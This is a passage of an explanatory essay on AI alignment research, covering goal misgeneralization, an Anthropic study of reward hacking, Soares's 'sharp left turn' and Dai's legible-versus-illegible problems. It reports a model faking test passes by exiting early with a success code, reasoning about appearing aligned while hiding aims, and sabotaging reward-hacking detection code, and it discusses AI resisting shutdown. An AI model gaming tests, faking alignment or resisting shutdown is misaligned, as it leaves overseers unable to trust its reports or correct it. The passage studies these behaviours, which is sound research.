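Experiments have shown that an accurate objective is not enough by itself. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding obstacles. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to go right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Ngo treats the term as another name for inner misalignment.

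Shah and other researchers collected more examples the same year. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept losing points.

These agents had stopped learning by the time they failed. In the low-stakes setting, they would have kept learning from the points they lost. Langosco's group found that moving the coin in even a small percentage of training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. The experiments are therefore evidence against training a system once and then trusting it, but they are consistent with Christiano's claim that a good objective and continued training are enough when individual mistakes do little harm. They are weak evidence about more capable systems, because an agent in a simple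 video game has no reason to hide what it has learned.

### When a bad reward does wider damage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in which a flaw in the objective seemed to change much more than the behaviour it rewarded. They told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either extra training documents or its instructions. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass. They then trained the model with rewards on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

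The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to behave worse on tests of quite different behavior, in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

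Ordinary safety training, which used prompts resembling a chat, made the model behave well in conversation. It remained misaligned when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. Three other measures worked better:

- Preventing the model from cheating in the first place.
- Using a wider variety of situations in safety training.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. This reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

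The first measure worked, which supports starting with the objective. If MacDiarmid and colleagues had scored the programming tasks accurately, the model would not have learned from cheating, and the wider problems would probably not have appeared.

Inoculation prompting complicates this. With it, the rewards were as bad as before and the model cheated just as much, but it became far less misaligned. The effect of a reward evidently depends on how the model interprets the behaviour being rewarded. This fits Turner's picture of reward as a chisel. It also means developers can't judge an objective by its scores alone, because two training runs with the same scores can produce very different systems.

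The experiment also shows how a small error could do more harm than it seems to. A faked test result does little harm by itself, so someone adding up the losses from separate decisions would count it as almost nothing. But if rewarding it makes the model more likely to sabotage other work, the total harm is greater. Christiano's argument holds here only if the objective also gives low scores to the sabotage, and the developers keep training on the work where it happens. The chat-based safety training didn't meet the second condition, because it didn't cover the agent tasks.

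MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked. Their results show that the damage can spread, but not how often it does when developers try to prevent it.

### Does the warm-up avoid the hard part?

Nate Soares is more concerned with which failures researchers work on than with how they label them. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that an AI will at some point become good at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

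His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. Once people could reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their purpose, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

Soares also explains why ability should carry over better than alignment. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, so one that learns from enough of them will tend to reason well in general. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what people want. Once it reasons well, it will also infer that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, which gives it a reason to discard any habits of obedience it learned earlier.

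He imagines a company that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable and starts trying to avoid being shut down.

According to Soares, nearly all current approaches assume this problem away or direct attention elsewhere. In a second essay that July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he goes through various research proposals to explain why he considers the problem neglected.

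The low-stakes problem sets the sharp left turn aside, because an AI that can threaten the world before its developers retrain it is not in a low-stakes setting. Soares also thinks that aiming an AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. Outer alignment is closer to deciding where to aim, so he would regard it as the easier part of the problem.

Christiano chose the problem partly because it is easier, so they disagree about whether solving it would help with the rest. That depends on why alignment fails during the turn. If the AI acquires new goals that no earlier feedback could have prevented, scoring its earlier work more accurately would help little. If the danger is that people can't understand what a suddenly more capable AI is planning, a method for extracting what it knows could help them notice the plan in time.

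It also depends on how quickly the AI gains new abilities. If they develop over many rounds of retraining, people can keep correcting the AI with a good objective, but if they arrive between one round and the next, the AI may be able to prevent the next round.

Soares acknowledges that he largely states his prediction instead of arguing for it. He accepts that sceptics will probably see little evidence to change their minds until it is too late. He says he might change his own mind given a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify these thresholds in advance. Turner considers the analogy with evolution loose and thinks the way individual people acquire their values is much more relevant. Soares also grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust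 their training.

His complaint is strongest if the whole field works on warm-up problems. He thinks alignment is about as difficult as mastering other sciences has been, and he is pessimistic because he sees so few people working on the central difficulties. A few researchers can start with objectives without preventing others from studying the sharp left turn, but if everyone postpones studying it until they have solved something easier, they may run out of time.

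### Could solving visible problems make things worse?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. In Dai's terms, a problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI into use until it is solved, and illegible if they may overlook it. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay using the AI.

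Suppose a company won't release an AI until it stops visibly cheating, which will take three years to fix. An obscure problem will also take three years to solve. If outside researchers help fix the cheating in one year, the company will release the AI two years before anyone solves the obscure problem, and the researchers' help will have made the world more dangerous.

Dai adds that the value of a project can change partway through. It may be worth working on a problem until leaders understand it, and then better to switch to one they don't yet understand. Helping leaders understand a problem doesn't carry the same risk as solving it, because knowing about an unsolved problem gives them another reason to wait.

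This argument applies to some work on objectives. Developers can see when a model tampers with tests, and customers complain about it, so companies have their own reasons to fix it. Better methods of supervision could also let companies use AI for work that people can't check. The chat-based safety training in Anthropic's experiment illustrates the danger, because it removed the misbehaviour that a casual user would see but not the misbehaviour in agent tasks.

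Other work on objectives makes hidden problems easier to see. The diamond-in-the-vault example from Christiano and colleagues makes it easier to explain to an executive how an AI could know about a theft, score well in training and still report that nothing is wrong. Christiano's detailed stories of failure also help in this way, even when he finds no algorithm that prevents the failures.

Dai's argument also assumes that leaders will wait for a solution to a problem they understand. One reader doubted this and expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving a legible problem would make the released system safer without bringing the release forward much. Another reader pointed out that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to explain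 it.

Even sympathetic readers had reservations. In the comments on Dai's post, one agreed with much of it but wasn't very worried that progress on legible problems would make people overconfident. Another asked for concrete examples, which the post lacked. Dai later supplied a long list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions against catastrophe. He also says that AI systems' competence at philosophy remains largely illegible, and therefore neglected.

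The low-stakes problem does not require an AI to be good at philosophy. An AI could satisfy Christiano's definition by doing as well as an aligned AI of similar ability, even if both reasoned badly about what people should want in the long run. Dai doubts that anyone can make all the problems on his list clear to the people who matter. One of his remaining hopes is that future AI advisers will understand these problems. Those advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and people would need reason to trust what they say.
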